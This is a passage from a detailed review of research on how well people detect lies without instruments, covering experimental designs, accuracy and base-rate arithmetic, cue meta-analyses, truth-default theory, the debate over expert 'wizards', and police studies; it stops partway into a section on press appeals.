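# Human lie detection and the limits of training people to detect deception

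## How lie detection is tested and scored

Human lie detection is the attempt to judge, by watching and listening without instruments, whether another person is lying. Police officers, customs officials, employers and parents all do it, and courts rely on it. Model jury instructions in one US federal circuit direct jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" (Bond and DePaulo, 2006, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*). The belief that lying has physical signs is ancient. *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection*, by Vrij, Granhag and Porter, describes a Chinese practice of about 1000 BC in which suspects had to chew rice powder and spit it out. Dry powder was taken as a sign of lying, because fear was thought to dry the mouth.

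Psychologists have been testing how well people detect lies since at least the early 1940s. Participants usually do slightly better than chance, and most training in reading behaviour makes little difference to their accuracy. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers design the experiments and score the answers.

In this research, a lie is deliberate, so a witness who misremembers the colour of a car says something false but does not lie. Vrij and colleagues define deception as an attempt, successful or not, to make someone else believe something the communicator considers untrue, without forewarning them. Levine (2014), a communication researcher, treats lies as outright falsehoods, one kind of deception alongside omission, evasion and equivocation. The standard experiments use outright falsehoods.

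### The standard experiment

Researchers recruit senders, the people whose statements others will judge. Most are college students. The researchers randomly assign each sender to lie or tell the truth, or have each sender do both. When chance decides who lies, a systematic difference between the true and false statements comes from the lying and not from the sort of person who tends to lie. Senders may talk about a film they have just watched, an object in a pocket, some missing money, or their opinion on a controversial issue. Some designs are closer to police work. In an experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, described by Vrij and colleagues, participants went to a shop to buy something or to steal a wallet, and an interviewer then questioned both groups about the visit.

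The researchers record the statements and play them to judges, who do not know the senders and decide whether each statement is a lie or the truth. In the typical study in Bond and DePaulo's review of this literature, 41 judges each considered 16 statements, one from each of 16 senders, and a statement lasted 52 seconds. Judges usually had both picture and sound. They had no special training or polygraph record, and they could not replay the tape, for example to count blinks. Most studies asked for a verdict of lie or truth, while others asked for a rating of honesty on a scale. Half of the statements were lies for 343 of the 384 groups of judges in the review. The researchers then compare the verdicts with whether each statement was true.

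Critics object that a sender who lies on an experimenter's orders has little reason to be nervous, because the experimenter has condoned the lie and little happens to a sender who fails to convince. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, find this objection in both the police-training literature and academic psychology. Some of the critics argue that a lie produces visible signs only if it matters to the liar, so they dismiss much of the laboratory work as irrelevant to criminal cases.

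Researchers have answered in part by raising the stakes. In a 1997 experiment, Frank and Ekman gave participants the chance to "steal" $50, which they could keep if they persuaded an interviewer that they had not taken it. Those who took the money and were disbelieved lost both the $50 and their $10-an-hour participation fee. The experimenters told some participants that failure would also mean up to an hour on a cold metal chair in a cramped, dark room, with blasts of 110-decibel noise at unpredictable moments. These stakes are still far lower than those in a murder inquiry, but ethics committees are unlikely to allow much more. Hartwig and Bond instead pooled 144 samples of senders to test whether lies become easier to predict from behaviour as conditions approach real cases. They found that detectability was stable across settings, which considerably weakens the objection.

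In another design, nobody tells participants whether to lie. For the recordings that Levine, in *NSF Truth and Lie Video Collection*, makes available to other researchers, each participant played a trivia game for a cash prize with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. Every participant had an opportunity to cheat, but nobody told them to cheat or what to say in the interview that followed. Those who cheated and denied it were lying by choice about an offence that the university could punish. The experimenters know for certain who cheated, so they know which denials are true. However, because participants are not randomly assigned to lie, those who cheat and deny it may differ in other ways from those who play fair. A difference between their interviews could come from the lying or from those other differences.

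### Ground truth in the laboratory and in police work

Both designs provide ground truth, or independent knowledge of whether the sender lied, which is necessary for scoring a judge. Experimenters in the laboratory get it with little effort because they gave the senders their instructions or watched the game.

Researchers can rarely be sure whether a suspect lied in a real police interview. They need evidence from outside the interview, and Vrij and colleagues list medical evidence, material evidence, DNA and reliable eyewitnesses as suitable sources. Often none is available. A confession or conviction is a poor substitute, because an interviewer who thought the suspect was lying may have pressed harder for it. The interviewer's judgment would then have helped produce the evidence used to score it. The US National Research Council described the same problem with polygraph testing in *The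 Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It concluded that in the field "truth is often hard to determine", and that it is also hard to separate the technique's contribution from that of the interrogator's skill.

In a few field settings, researchers can check whether someone lied. *Lie detection during high‐stakes truths and lies* used videotapes of routine traffic stops that ended in a search of the car. Students and police officers watched the tapes with the search cut out and judged whether the driver was lying. The study counted drivers as liars if the search found incriminating evidence and as truthful if it found none. This standard is far better than a hunch but not as good as a laboratory record, because a driver with nothing incriminating in the car may still have lied about where he was going.

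Field studies also have a selection problem. Researchers can use only the cases that somebody managed to prove, and those may not resemble cases in which an officer has nothing to go on except the suspect's manner. The lies in field studies are real, but researchers are less certain of the truth than they are in laboratory studies, where the lies are artificial. Most of the figures on lie detection come from laboratory studies.

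### What the scores mean

A judge's accuracy is the share of all statements, true and false, that the judge classifies correctly. It combines lie accuracy, the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and truth accuracy, the share of true statements that the judge calls true. A judge makes a false accusation by calling a true statement a lie, so the false-accusation rate is 100% minus truth accuracy. For example, a judge with a truth accuracy of 61% has a false-accusation rate of 39%.

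Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true more often than not, whether or not they are true. People therefore score better on truths than on lies, a pattern Levine calls the veracity effect in *Deception and Deception Detection*. The base rate is the share of statements in a setting that are lies, and it is 50% in most experiments.

A cue is a feature of behaviour, voice or wording that people think differs between lies and truths, such as gaze, pauses or the amount of detail. Demeanour is how a sender looks and sounds, apart from what they say. Researchers test a cue by having trained raters count or time it in recordings or transcripts, then comparing the totals for true and false statements. This does not require judges to guess which statements are lies.

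The result of such a comparison is usually an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups or conditions measured in standard deviations. (The g version includes a small correction for small samples.) If liars paused for 2.2 seconds on average and truth-tellers for 2.0, with a standard deviation of one second, the effect size would be 0.2. As a rough guide, Bond and DePaulo cite a survey of 474 lines of research in social psychology, in which 0.2 counts as small, 0.4 as medium and 0.6 as large. The size of d depends on which standard deviation the researcher divides by. For judges' verdicts, Bond and DePaulo preferred the standard deviation across judges, and if judges are all much alike, even a slight advantage over guessing can produce a sizeable d.

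Lie accuracy and truth accuracy have to be reported separately because very different judges can have the same overall score. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges correctly identified an average of 47% of lies and 61% of truths. When half the statements are lies, a judge with those rates has an overall accuracy of 54%. A more suspicious judge who correctly identifies 61% of lies and 47% of truths also scores 54%, but wrongly accuses 53% of honest people instead of 39%.

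A course that only makes students more suspicious will raise both the share of lies they catch and their false accusations, so catching more lies doesn't by itself show that their lie detection has improved. Bond and DePaulo found a similar pattern across studies: where judges caught more lies, they tended to believe fewer true statements (a correlation of −0.53). They concluded that studies differ mainly in how readily judges call something a lie, and much less in how well judges can tell lies from truths.

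### What happens when lies are rare

Hee Sun Park and Levine worked out how overall accuracy depends on the base rate:

accuracy = (truth accuracy × share of truths) + (lie accuracy × share of lies)

In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the proportion of lies to test its effect on accuracy in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest statements, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched.

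This matters because few real settings have the laboratory's even split of truths and lies. Levine interprets the evidence as showing that most people lie infrequently and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. As an illustration, suppose the judge with the 47% and 61% rates assesses 1,000 statements, 50 of which are lies.

| Out of 1,000 statements | 500 are lies | 50 are lies |
|---|---|---|
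| Lies the judge catches | 235 | about 24 |
| Lies the judge misses | 265 | about 26 |
| Truths the judge accepts | 305 | about 579 |
| False accusations | 195 | about 371 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 60% |
| Share of accusations that are right | 55% | 6% |

The judge is equally skilled in both columns. Accuracy rises because more of the statements are true and the judge is better at recognizing truths, but the accusations become nearly worthless. About 394 people are accused, but only 24 of them lied, so an accusation raises the chance that a statement is a lie from 5% to 6%. A judge who marked every statement true would score 95% without catching any liars.

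None of this shows up in an experiment where half the statements are lies. In the studies of that kind that Bond and DePaulo could score this way, about 56% of lie verdicts were right, close to the 55% in the middle column. That figure would be about nine times too high for an airport queue or a benefits office if one statement in twenty there were a lie.

Signal detection theory provides a measure of a judge's skill, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), that does not depend on how suspicious the judge is or on the proportion of statements that are lies. The theory assumes that every statement gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of dishonesty. The impressions from true statements form one bell curve, and those from lies form another of the same width, shifted towards "dishonest" if the judge has any skill. The judge sets a threshold and calls any statement above it a lie. The distance between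 the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. A d′ of zero means that lies and truths look the same to the judge.

To calculate it, take the rate at which the judge calls lies lies (0.47) and the rate at which the judge calls truths lies (0.39), convert each to a position on the standard normal curve (its z value), and subtract:

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.075 − (−0.279) ≈ 0.20

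Bond and DePaulo calculated an effect size for each sample and got a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. At an effect size of 0.20, the curves for lies and truths overlap over about 92% of their area, so most lies look like truths.

Moving the threshold makes accusations only slightly more reliable. A more trusting judge with the same d′ of 0.20 who accepts 90% of true statements would catch only about 14% of lies. Among the 1,000 statements with 50 lies, this judge would catch 7 lies and make 95 false accusations, so about 7% of accusations would be right, up from 6%. Far fewer truthful people would be accused, which is a real benefit, but an accusation would still be very weak evidence of a lie. For half of the accusations to be right at this base rate, the judge would have to accuse liars 19 times as often as truth-tellers, whereas the average judge accuses them 1.2 times as often.

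### Two senses of deception by AI

"Deception produced by AI" can mean two things, which call for different tests. The first is synthetic media, meaning a face, voice, video or text that an AI system produced and somebody passes off as real. The judge has to decide where the material came from, so ground truth is its origin, and a false accusation means calling a genuine recording fake. The content may still be true, as when a cloned voice reads out a true statement. The second is a false or misleading statement made by an AI system, which takes the place of the human sender. The judge may know that a machine wrote the words, and has to decide whether to believe them. Ground truth is harder to establish for a chatbot's answer if researchers want to call it a lie. Checking the facts can show that the answer was false, but the definition of a lie that researchers use for people excludes mistakes.

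## How well untrained people do, and why

The average accuracy of 54% comes from Bond and DePaulo, who pooled every English-language study they could find up to August 2005. They included 206 documents, 73 of them unpublished, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements from 4,435 senders.

They wanted to know how well people detect lies unaided, so they left out any study that trained its judges, told them what to pay attention to, or gave them aids such as polygraph records. They also left out studies in which the judge already knew the sender, studies with senders or judges under 17, and studies that showed judges only lies or only truths. The remaining studies mostly had students judge strangers, although about 12% of the groups consisted of people such as police officers, whose jobs might have made them better at it.

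### How steady the average is

In 292 of the 384 groups, judges simply chose between lie and truth, and the average accuracy across those groups was 53.98%. The middle half of the groups scored between 50% and 58%. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but much of this spread is luck, because small experiments give erratic averages. Bond and DePaulo estimated that chance differences between groups of judges produced 45% of the variance. Without those differences, the standard deviation between studies is about 4.5 percentage points. In the largest set of verdicts in the review, 161 judges made 10,304 judgments and were right 54.3% of the time.

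Researchers occasionally report accuracy of about 70%. Bond and DePaulo attribute this mainly to random variation, since such scores come from tests with few statements and only some of the judges achieve them. The average does not seem to depend on which studies journals publish, as accuracy was 53.2% in published studies and 53.8% in unpublished ones.

On average, judges called 57% of statements true. With noise again removed, the standard deviation between studies was about 8 percentage points. More trusting groups were neither more nor less accurate overall.

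### What judges see and hear

Sound helps judges more than pictures do. In fifty studies that compared media, judges who watched silent video did clearly worse than judges who had picture and sound (d = −0.44) or sound alone (d = −0.37), and also worse than judges who read a transcript. Judges with a transcript, a soundtrack or a full recording did about equally well. Across the whole literature, accuracy was 50.5% for silent video, 53.0% for sound alone and 54.0% for both together.

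The evidence casts some doubt on the idea that liars give themselves away through body language. In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen predicted that liars would control their faces well and their legs and feet badly. Bond and DePaulo found that judges who saw only a sender's face or only the body could not tell lies from truths. However, only nine groups of judges saw the body alone, and Bond and DePaulo consider the prediction largely untested.

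The evidence on motivation is mixed. In 20 studies that varied how much senders wanted to be believed, judges told lies from truths slightly better when senders were motivated (d = 0.17). But in comparisons between studies, accuracy was nearly the same with unmotivated senders (53.4%) as with motivated ones (53.9%).

Motivation had a clearer effect on whether judges believed the sender. Judges believed 57% of statements from unmotivated senders and 53% from motivated ones. On silent video the figures were 54% and 47%, while on sound recordings motivation made no reliable difference. Honest people who badly want to be believed can therefore look like liars. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people picture a liar as "tormented, anxious, or conscience stricken", and that someone afraid of being disbelieved fits this picture whether or not they are lying.

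Other conditions shift accuracy by a few points at most. Lies are slightly harder to detect when the sender has had time to prepare. Judges who had seen the sender before scored 56%, against 52% for those who had not. Judges who talked to the sender were more inclined than onlookers to believe what they heard, but no better at telling lies from truths.

### Why 54% and a d of 0.40 are the same result

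Bond and DePaulo also expressed accuracy as an effect size, with a d of about 0.40. That is larger than roughly 60% of the effects in a survey of 474 lines of social psychology research, so they argue that the ability "should not be dismissed". Earlier, smaller reviews had reported values between 0.86 and 1.14, which would have made lie detection one of the stronger effects in the field.

Judges can have a respectable d and still get a poor percentage right, because d is their advantage divided by the spread of scores between judges. Suppose all judges are equally skilled and accept 61% of truths and 53% of lies, a gap of 8 percentage points. If each judge sees eight truths and eight lies, chance alone will make each acceptance rate vary between judges with a standard deviation of about 17 points. Dividing 8 by 17 gives a d of a little under 0.5. If each judge instead sees 32 truths and 32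 lies, the standard deviation halves and d rises to about 0.9, even though the judges are no better at detecting lies.

The effect size is good evidence that people have some ability, because their advantage over chance is clearly distinguishable from noise. The 54% accuracy rate is more useful to someone who has to act on a single judgment, such as an employer or a juror.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

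Researchers have offered two explanations for the low figure. Judges may rely on the wrong cues, or liars and truth-tellers may behave so similarly that there is little to notice. Teaching judges the right cues should help a good deal if the first explanation is correct, but very little if the second is.

Surveys seem to support the explanation that people rely on the wrong cues. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes a study of 58 countries. In 51 of them, the most frequently reported belief about lying was that it is linked to gaze. But liars avoid eye contact barely more often than truth-tellers do.

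The main evidence that cues are weak is *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003), which combined results on 158 cues from 120 studies. Most of the cues had little or no relation to lying. Liars gave fewer details on average, and their stories were somewhat less plausible and less logically structured. Their voices were higher and their pupils more dilated. Fidgeting, blushing and stumbling over words were not reliable signs.

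Even the better cues are only tendencies. The number of details a person gives has a correlation of −0.20 with lying, so in a random pair of one liar and one truth-teller, the truth-teller would give more detail only about 61% of the time. Gaze aversion has a correlation of 0.05, so the liar would look away more about 53% of the time. A judge also rarely knows how much detail a stranger normally gives, or how high that stranger's voice usually is.

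### The lens model

Hartwig and Bond tested the two explanations against each other with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for judgments about things people cannot observe directly. Judges cannot see whether a sender is lying, so they have to judge from cues that may go with lying. Researchers can measure how strongly each cue correlates with actual lying and how strongly it correlates with the judges' verdicts. If judges rely on the wrong cues, the two sets of correlations should not match.

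Hartwig and Bond first measured how strongly 66 cues were related to judges' verdicts, using 153 groups of senders. They did not ask judges what they had relied on, because people may not know. Thirty cues were more strongly related to verdicts than gaze aversion was, even though gaze aversion is a popular answer in surveys. Judges were more likely to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent or ambivalent, or whose stories were implausible.

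Their second meta-analysis compared these results with DePaulo and colleagues' data on actual lying. The table gives some of the correlations. A positive figure means that people show more of the cue when they are lying, or when others judge them to be lying.

| Cue | Correlation with a verdict of lying | Correlation with actual lying |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Plausible story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
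| Uncertain voice | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Nervous appearance | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Gaze aversion | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Arm movements | 0.37 | −0.19 |
| Seeming competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |

Across the 57 cues with data on both, a cue's correlation with judges' verdicts tended to rise with its correlation with lying (r = 0.59). Judges mostly interpret cues in the right direction, but they treat them as much stronger signs of lying or honesty than they are. The average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with verdicts and only 0.09 with lying. After Hartwig and Bond adjusted for this exaggeration, arm movements were the only cue whose use by judges differed significantly from what the evidence would justify.

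These two sets of correlations came largely from different studies, so Hartwig and Bond's third meta-analysis used 25 groups of senders for whom researchers had measured both. The two sets matched even more closely in these groups, with an average correlation of 0.72. Judges were also more accurate in studies where the match was closer.

The fourth meta-analysis considered several cues at once. In the lens model, accuracy is the product of three quantities:

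accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict verdicts) × (how well the two predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.21 is Bond and DePaulo's effect size for accuracy, expressed as a correlation. The smallest number on the right-hand side is 0.36, which measures how well the cues predict lying, so weak cues limit accuracy most. If judges weighted the cues perfectly and the match rose to 1, accuracy would increase only from 0.21 to 0.23. In lens-model studies of other kinds of judgment, cues predict the thing being judged with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lying that well, the same judges would reach about 0.47 without using the cues any better.

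The 0.93 is an estimate that Hartwig and Bond calculated by dividing 0.21 by the other two figures, not a result measured in any study. The calculation assumes that the part of lying the cues fail to predict is unrelated to the part of people's verdicts they fail to predict. When Hartwig and Bond relaxed that assumption, using values typical of other kinds of judgment, the match fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even if the match is only 0.73, making it perfect would raise accuracy only to about 0.27.

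Judges do make some mistakes about cues. Of all the cues in the table, seeming competent is the most strongly related to being believed, but it is almost unrelated to telling the truth, although only three studies tested its relation to lying. An honest person who seems incompetent is therefore less likely to be believed. But correcting such mistakes would not turn ordinary people into good lie detectors, and Hartwig and Bond conclude that finding ways to make liars and truth-tellers behave differently would help more.

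### How much the cues contain when combined

Several weak cues might still be informative together. Hartwig and Bond's 2014 meta-analysis covered studies that had used a statistical equation to predict lying from two or more cues. Within those studies, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with actual lying, compared with 0.43 for the best single cue. Equations with more cues did not reliably predict lying better.

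An equation fitted to one set of statements will partly reflect the quirks of that set. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would fall to 0.42 on new statements, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 68%. This is well above 54% and suggests that behaviour contains more information than judges use. But the equations had two advantages over a person listening to a stranger. Raters had already scored every cue, and the researchers knew which statements were lies when they fitted the equations. The 68% is a calculation from the average study, since Hartwig and Bond did not run the equations on new statements.

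Leanne ten Brinke, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, studied public appeals, some of them made by murderers. She and her colleagues found that a combination of raised eyebrows, smiles, fewer words and tentative language could distinguish honest appeals from deceptive ones with 90% accuracy. But those findings did not hold when her latest paper applied them to new cases, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

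Levine calls cue research "a poster child" for the replication crisis in social science, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the work. He complains that researchers try many analyses and report the ones that work, fit their equations too closely to one set of data, and seldom test them on another. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, the psychologist Timothy Luke uses published data and computer simulations to argue that many reported cue effects may be greatly inflated, because journals favour positive results, many cues have been studied only a few times, and those studies are often too small. In a small study, only a large difference reaches statistical significance. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published average will be too high, and even a cue with no relation to lying can look useful.

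Of the 125 documents in Hartwig and Bond's 2014 review, 33 were unpublished, and lies were no harder to predict in those than in the published ones. This is some evidence against the simplest form of publication bias, in which studies with failed results go unpublished. It does not rule out selective analysis, which could affect a doctoral thesis as much as a journal article.

If Luke is right, cues are even weaker than assumed in the lens model, and the wrong-cue explanation becomes still less plausible. But if cues predicted lying with a correlation below about 0.33, the match in the equation would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. In that case, either judges would be picking up something that raters had not measured, or the estimate of judges' accuracy would also be too high.

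### Believing by default

Weak cues explain why people cannot tell lies from truths very well, but not why they lean towards belief. According to Levine's truth-default theory, people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be a lie. They miss most lies unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction with known facts or a warning from somebody else.

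Levine thinks it is sensible to believe what other people say. When lies are rare, someone who does this will usually be right, and will not have to spend time checking or insult honest people by doubting them. The drawback is that an occasional liar succeeds.

Philosophers debate when a listener is entitled to believe a speaker. Elizabeth Fricker has argued that listeners should monitor speakers for signs that they cannot be trusted. *Deception detection research*, a chapter on the epistemology of testimony, applies the experiments to her work and argues that their results carry over to ordinary conversation. If they do, such monitoring offers little protection against lies, at least when the listener can judge only by the speaker's manner.

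The theory also predicts the straight-line rise in accuracy that Levine and colleagues found as lies became rarer. Based on Bond and DePaulo's averages, accuracy would rise from 47% when every statement is a lie to 61% when every statement is true.

The line may not be straight outside the laboratory, because a straight line depends on judges being equally trusting whatever the share of lies. Bond and DePaulo think such constant trust is unlikely. People have some idea of where lying is common, and a buyer who expects to be cheated will believe less of what a seller says. Liars also have some idea of where people are most trusting, and those who can choose will go there.

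The default itself is also hard to test in a standard experiment, because asking someone whether a statement is a lie raises a possibility that, according to Levine, people normally ignore. Judges still call 57% of statements true, and Bond and DePaulo suspect that people are more trusting in everyday life. But they also attribute the lean towards belief to people's reluctance to imply that someone is a liar and to senders' efforts to seem honest. The 57% is what we would expect from truth-default theory, but it isn't strong evidence for the theory over these other explanations.

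### Unconscious detection and confidence

A rival view is that people detect lies unconsciously. In *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2014), ten Brinke and colleagues showed participants videos of people denying a theft, which some of them had committed as part of the experiment. Participants did poorly when asked directly who was lying. They then sorted words about honesty or deception while seeing pictures of the same people, and their reaction times suggested that they associated the liars more closely with deception. The researchers argued that conscious reasoning, including false beliefs about how liars behave, interferes with an accurate instinct.

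Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg objected in *No Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2015) that a reliable difference in average reaction times does not mean that anyone can identify a liar. With enough measurements, two sets of reaction times can have reliably different averages even if they overlap almost completely. When Franz and von Luxburg used the reaction times to classify individual senders, they did not find the accurate detection that ten Brinke and colleagues' paper had suggested. Ten Brinke and colleagues had compared a percentage from the direct question with a significance test from the indirect one, which are not on the same scale. The same distinction between a difference in averages and accuracy in individual cases applies to a d of 0.40 and an accuracy of 54%.

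The lens model supports the modest claim that people's intuitions about lying are better than their stated beliefs about liars. Their verdicts follow the valid cues more closely than those beliefs do, but they are still right only 54% of the time.

People also cannot tell which of their verdicts to trust. In *The Accuracy-Confidence Correlation in the Detection of Deception* (1997), DePaulo and colleagues pooled the studies that had measured both confidence and accuracy and found an average correlation of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. A judge who feels certain is hardly more likely to be right than one who is guessing. Ekman has suggested that people are poor at detecting lies partly because they get too little feedback on their mistakes, and this could also explain their misplaced confidence. People often never find out that they believed a lie, and when they disbelieve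 an honest person, they may take the person's denials as more lying.

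## The search for people who are unusually good at detecting lies

A small number of people might detect lies much better than the 54% average. Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan, a psychologist at the University of San Francisco, looked for them among people whose work involves judging honesty. For their 1991 paper *Who Can Catch a Liar?*, they tested about 500 people, including Secret Service agents, federal polygraph examiners and court judges. According to Science News' *Deception Detection*, the test used ten one-minute videos of nurses. Each nurse talked about a pleasant nature film she was supposedly watching. Half the nurses were really watching gruesome medical footage and had to hide their reactions.

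Only the Secret Service agents did better than chance as a group. One person's score on ten videos means little, because guessers' scores have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The average of 30 guessers has a standard deviation of only about 3 points, so luck is a less convincing explanation for a group's success than for an individual's. But Ekman and O'Sullivan tested several groups, which made it more likely that at least one would stand out by chance. Everyone also saw the same ten nurses, and the agents might have done less well with ten others.

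Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank (1999), in *A Few Can Catch a Liar*, reported that three more groups were highly accurate, this time at judging whether people were lying about their opinions. Two of the groups worked in law enforcement and the third were clinical psychologists. The researchers had chosen all three for their special interest in deception or skill at detecting it, so the results don't apply to the average detective or therapist. The researchers accept that most professionals concerned with lying do poorly.

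### The "wizards" and the problem of luck

O'Sullivan and Ekman searched for people who were exceptionally good at detecting lies, whom they called "wizards". They screened many thousands of people with short videos and gave high scorers further tests. The tests covered lies about opinions, crimes and feelings.

Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal objected in 2007 that chance could explain the wizards' scores. Suppose, for example, that 12,000 people take a ten-statement test and all of them guess. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024. There are ten ways to get exactly nine right, each with the same probability, so the chance of getting at least nine right is 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%. About 129 people would therefore score 90% or more without any ability.

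Most people do slightly better than guessing, so high scores are more common than they would be if everyone guessed. The table shows how many of the 12,000 would pass a series of ten-statement tests if everyone had the same chance of being right about each statement.

| People still in the running | Everyone is right 50% of the time | Everyone is right 54% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12,000 | 12,000 |
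| After scoring at least 9 on the first test | 129 | 241 |
| After also scoring at least 8 on a second test | 7 | 21 |
| After also scoring at least 8 on a third test | fewer than 1 | 2 |

People who passed the first test by luck would average only 50% or 54% on the second, like everyone else. A high score on one test is therefore very weak evidence of talent when thousands of people have taken it. After two retests, at most about two people would have passed every test by luck, so a larger number would be hard to explain by chance.

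This works only if researchers fix the rule in advance and apply it strictly. If a pass on either of the later tests were enough, luck alone would produce about 14 wizards in the first column and 41 in the second. But strict rules also exclude many skilled people. Someone whose true accuracy is 80% would get at least nine right on the first test only 38% of the time, and would pass all three tests about 17% of the time.

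O'Sullivan replied to Bond and Uysal in *Unicorns or Tiger Woods?*, a title that contrasts mythical lie detectors with very rare ones. She maintained that they had misrepresented how she and Ekman selected their experts. One of her and Ekman's findings is also difficult to explain by luck. According to *High stakes lies* (Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft, 2015), law professionals did significantly better with lies about a crime than with lies about emotions, while therapists showed the opposite pattern. Lucky guesses should not depend on profession, so if the same pattern kept appearing in new samples, it would be good evidence of a real but narrow skill.

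The argument grew bitter in 2008, when Bond criticised two of the Ekman group's publications, suggesting incompetence in one case and suppression of data in the other. Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank (2008) replied in *Scoring and reporting* that his claims rested mainly on a "tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript he had kept for more than a decade. An outsider would need the original scores to settle that part of the dispute.

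Repeated testing is a better way to settle whether wizards exist, but its results so far are mixed. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who has long studied police lie detection, told Science News that in his early findings "none was consistently good or consistently bad" and that nobody scored 80% overall. But two American correctional officers who judged statements by paroled felons scored over 80% in a first assessment and 90% in a second. A strict retest should find people like them, but two people are too few to show how common such ability is.

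### How much judges differ in ability

In 2008, Bond and DePaulo asked how much of the variation in judges' scores reflects ability and how much comes from the tests being short. They analyzed 247 samples from 142 studies. Bower reports totals of 19,801 judges and 2,945 senders in *Lie defectives*, a Science News article on the work.

Judges' scores will vary even if their ability does not. On a test with 16 statements, people who each have a 54% chance of being right about every statement will have scores with a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points. Now suppose that a researcher gives the test to a large group and finds a standard deviation of 13 points. Variances, which are squared standard deviations, can be added together:

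observed variance = variance in ability + variance from chance

169 = 14 + 155

The square root of 14 is about 3.7, so the standard deviation of the judges' true ability in this simplified example is less than 4 points. Only about 8% of the observed variance reflects ability. Someone who scored 80%, 26 points above average, would be expected to beat the average by only about 2 points on the next test, so the high score would probably be a poor reason to hire that person as an expert lie detector.

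Bond and DePaulo devised a correction that estimates how widely scores would range if a test were infinitely long. They found that individual differences in accuracy were small. The best scores in the studies were no higher than guessing would have produced, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. A substantial minority of the studies tested experienced judges on lies relevant to their professions, so a mismatch between the tests and the judges' work cannot easily explain the whole result.

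Earlier comparisons of professionals with other people had come out much the same. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* gives the averages from Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review as 54.51% for people whose work should have given them experience with lies and 53.31% for novices. Michael Aamodt and Heather Custer also found the two groups nearly level in their own 2006 meta-analysis, *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*

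O'Sullivan was not persuaded. She told Bower that people do differ significantly in accuracy "if you pick your subjects appropriately", and that professional experience enables some of them to detect certain kinds of lies quickly. She has a point, because a small overall spread in ability is compatible with a few exceptional people. If one judge in 1,000 achieved 90% accuracy while everyone else achieved 54%, the standard deviation in ability would be only about 1 percentage point. But a small spread is much harder to reconcile with the idea that whole professions are good at detecting lies, or that an agency could use a short test to find enough wizards to staff a department.

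Judgments of honesty depended more on the sender than on the judge. Some people seem honest, and others dishonest, whether or not they are telling the truth. Judges in the studies believed liars who seemed highly credible more often than truth-tellers who did not, so a person who is rarely fooled may have met few convincing liars. Judges also differed in how truthful they considered people in general, which affected how often they called someone a liar. A later study, *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018), likewise reported no individual differences in detecting deception, in either a foreign or a native language.

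### Whether high stakes make lies easier to detect

Defenders of professional lie detection also object that laboratory lies carry too little risk, which could mean that laboratory tests underestimate experienced officers. Hartwig and Bond's finding that detectability is stable across settings counts against this. But they measured how well a statistical equation could detect lies from behaviour, and officers might still recognise something in a real suspect that they wouldn't see in a student.

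For *Detecting True Lies* (2004), Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull tested police officers with videotapes of real suspects in police interviews. Wright Whelan and colleagues report that the officers' accuracy was 65%. In four other studies by members of the same team, also with police interviews, average accuracy was 64%, 68%, 69% and 72%. These figures are too consistent, and too far above 54%, to dismiss as luck.

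The officers' 65% score may not reflect police skill. Restrictions on who could see the tapes prevented the researchers from testing ordinary people. Students might have scored just as well, in which case the tapes would explain the result. The studies also compared true and false passages from people who were guilty of crimes. An officer who can tell when a guilty man is lying may still wrongly accuse an innocent man who is frightened of being charged.

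*Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (O'Sullivan, Frank, Hurley and colleagues, 2009) combined 23 studies of 31 police groups in eight countries. It counted a lie as high-stakes if it was personally involving or could bring the liar substantial rewards or punishments. Officers who judged high-stakes lies were significantly more accurate than officers who judged low-stakes ones. This is the best meta-analytic support for the objection, but it is not independent of the five police-interview studies, because all five were among the 23. The comparison is also between studies, which differed in their senders, their officers and how the lies came about, as well as in the stakes.

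Other evidence goes against it. In their 2008 analysis, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were no more accurate with highly motivated liars, such as crime suspects, than with less motivated ones. *The truth about lies* (2010) argues that trained professionals often miss high-stakes lies too. One of its examples is an experiment in which Vrij and Mann showed police officers press appeals by relatives of missing or murdered people. Some of the relatives were responsible for the crime. O'Sullivan and colleagues did not mark that experiment as part of their analysis.

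### Police officers and students watching the same lies

Press appeals are public, so researchers can show them to anyone. This let Wright Whelan and colleagues make the comparison that was missing from the police-interview studies. They collected 36 appeals from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, half honest and half deceptive. All the deceptive appealers were later convicted of involvement in their relative's death or, in one case, kidnapping. In the honest cases, either a court convicted someone else or the relative was found with no evidence of a crime.

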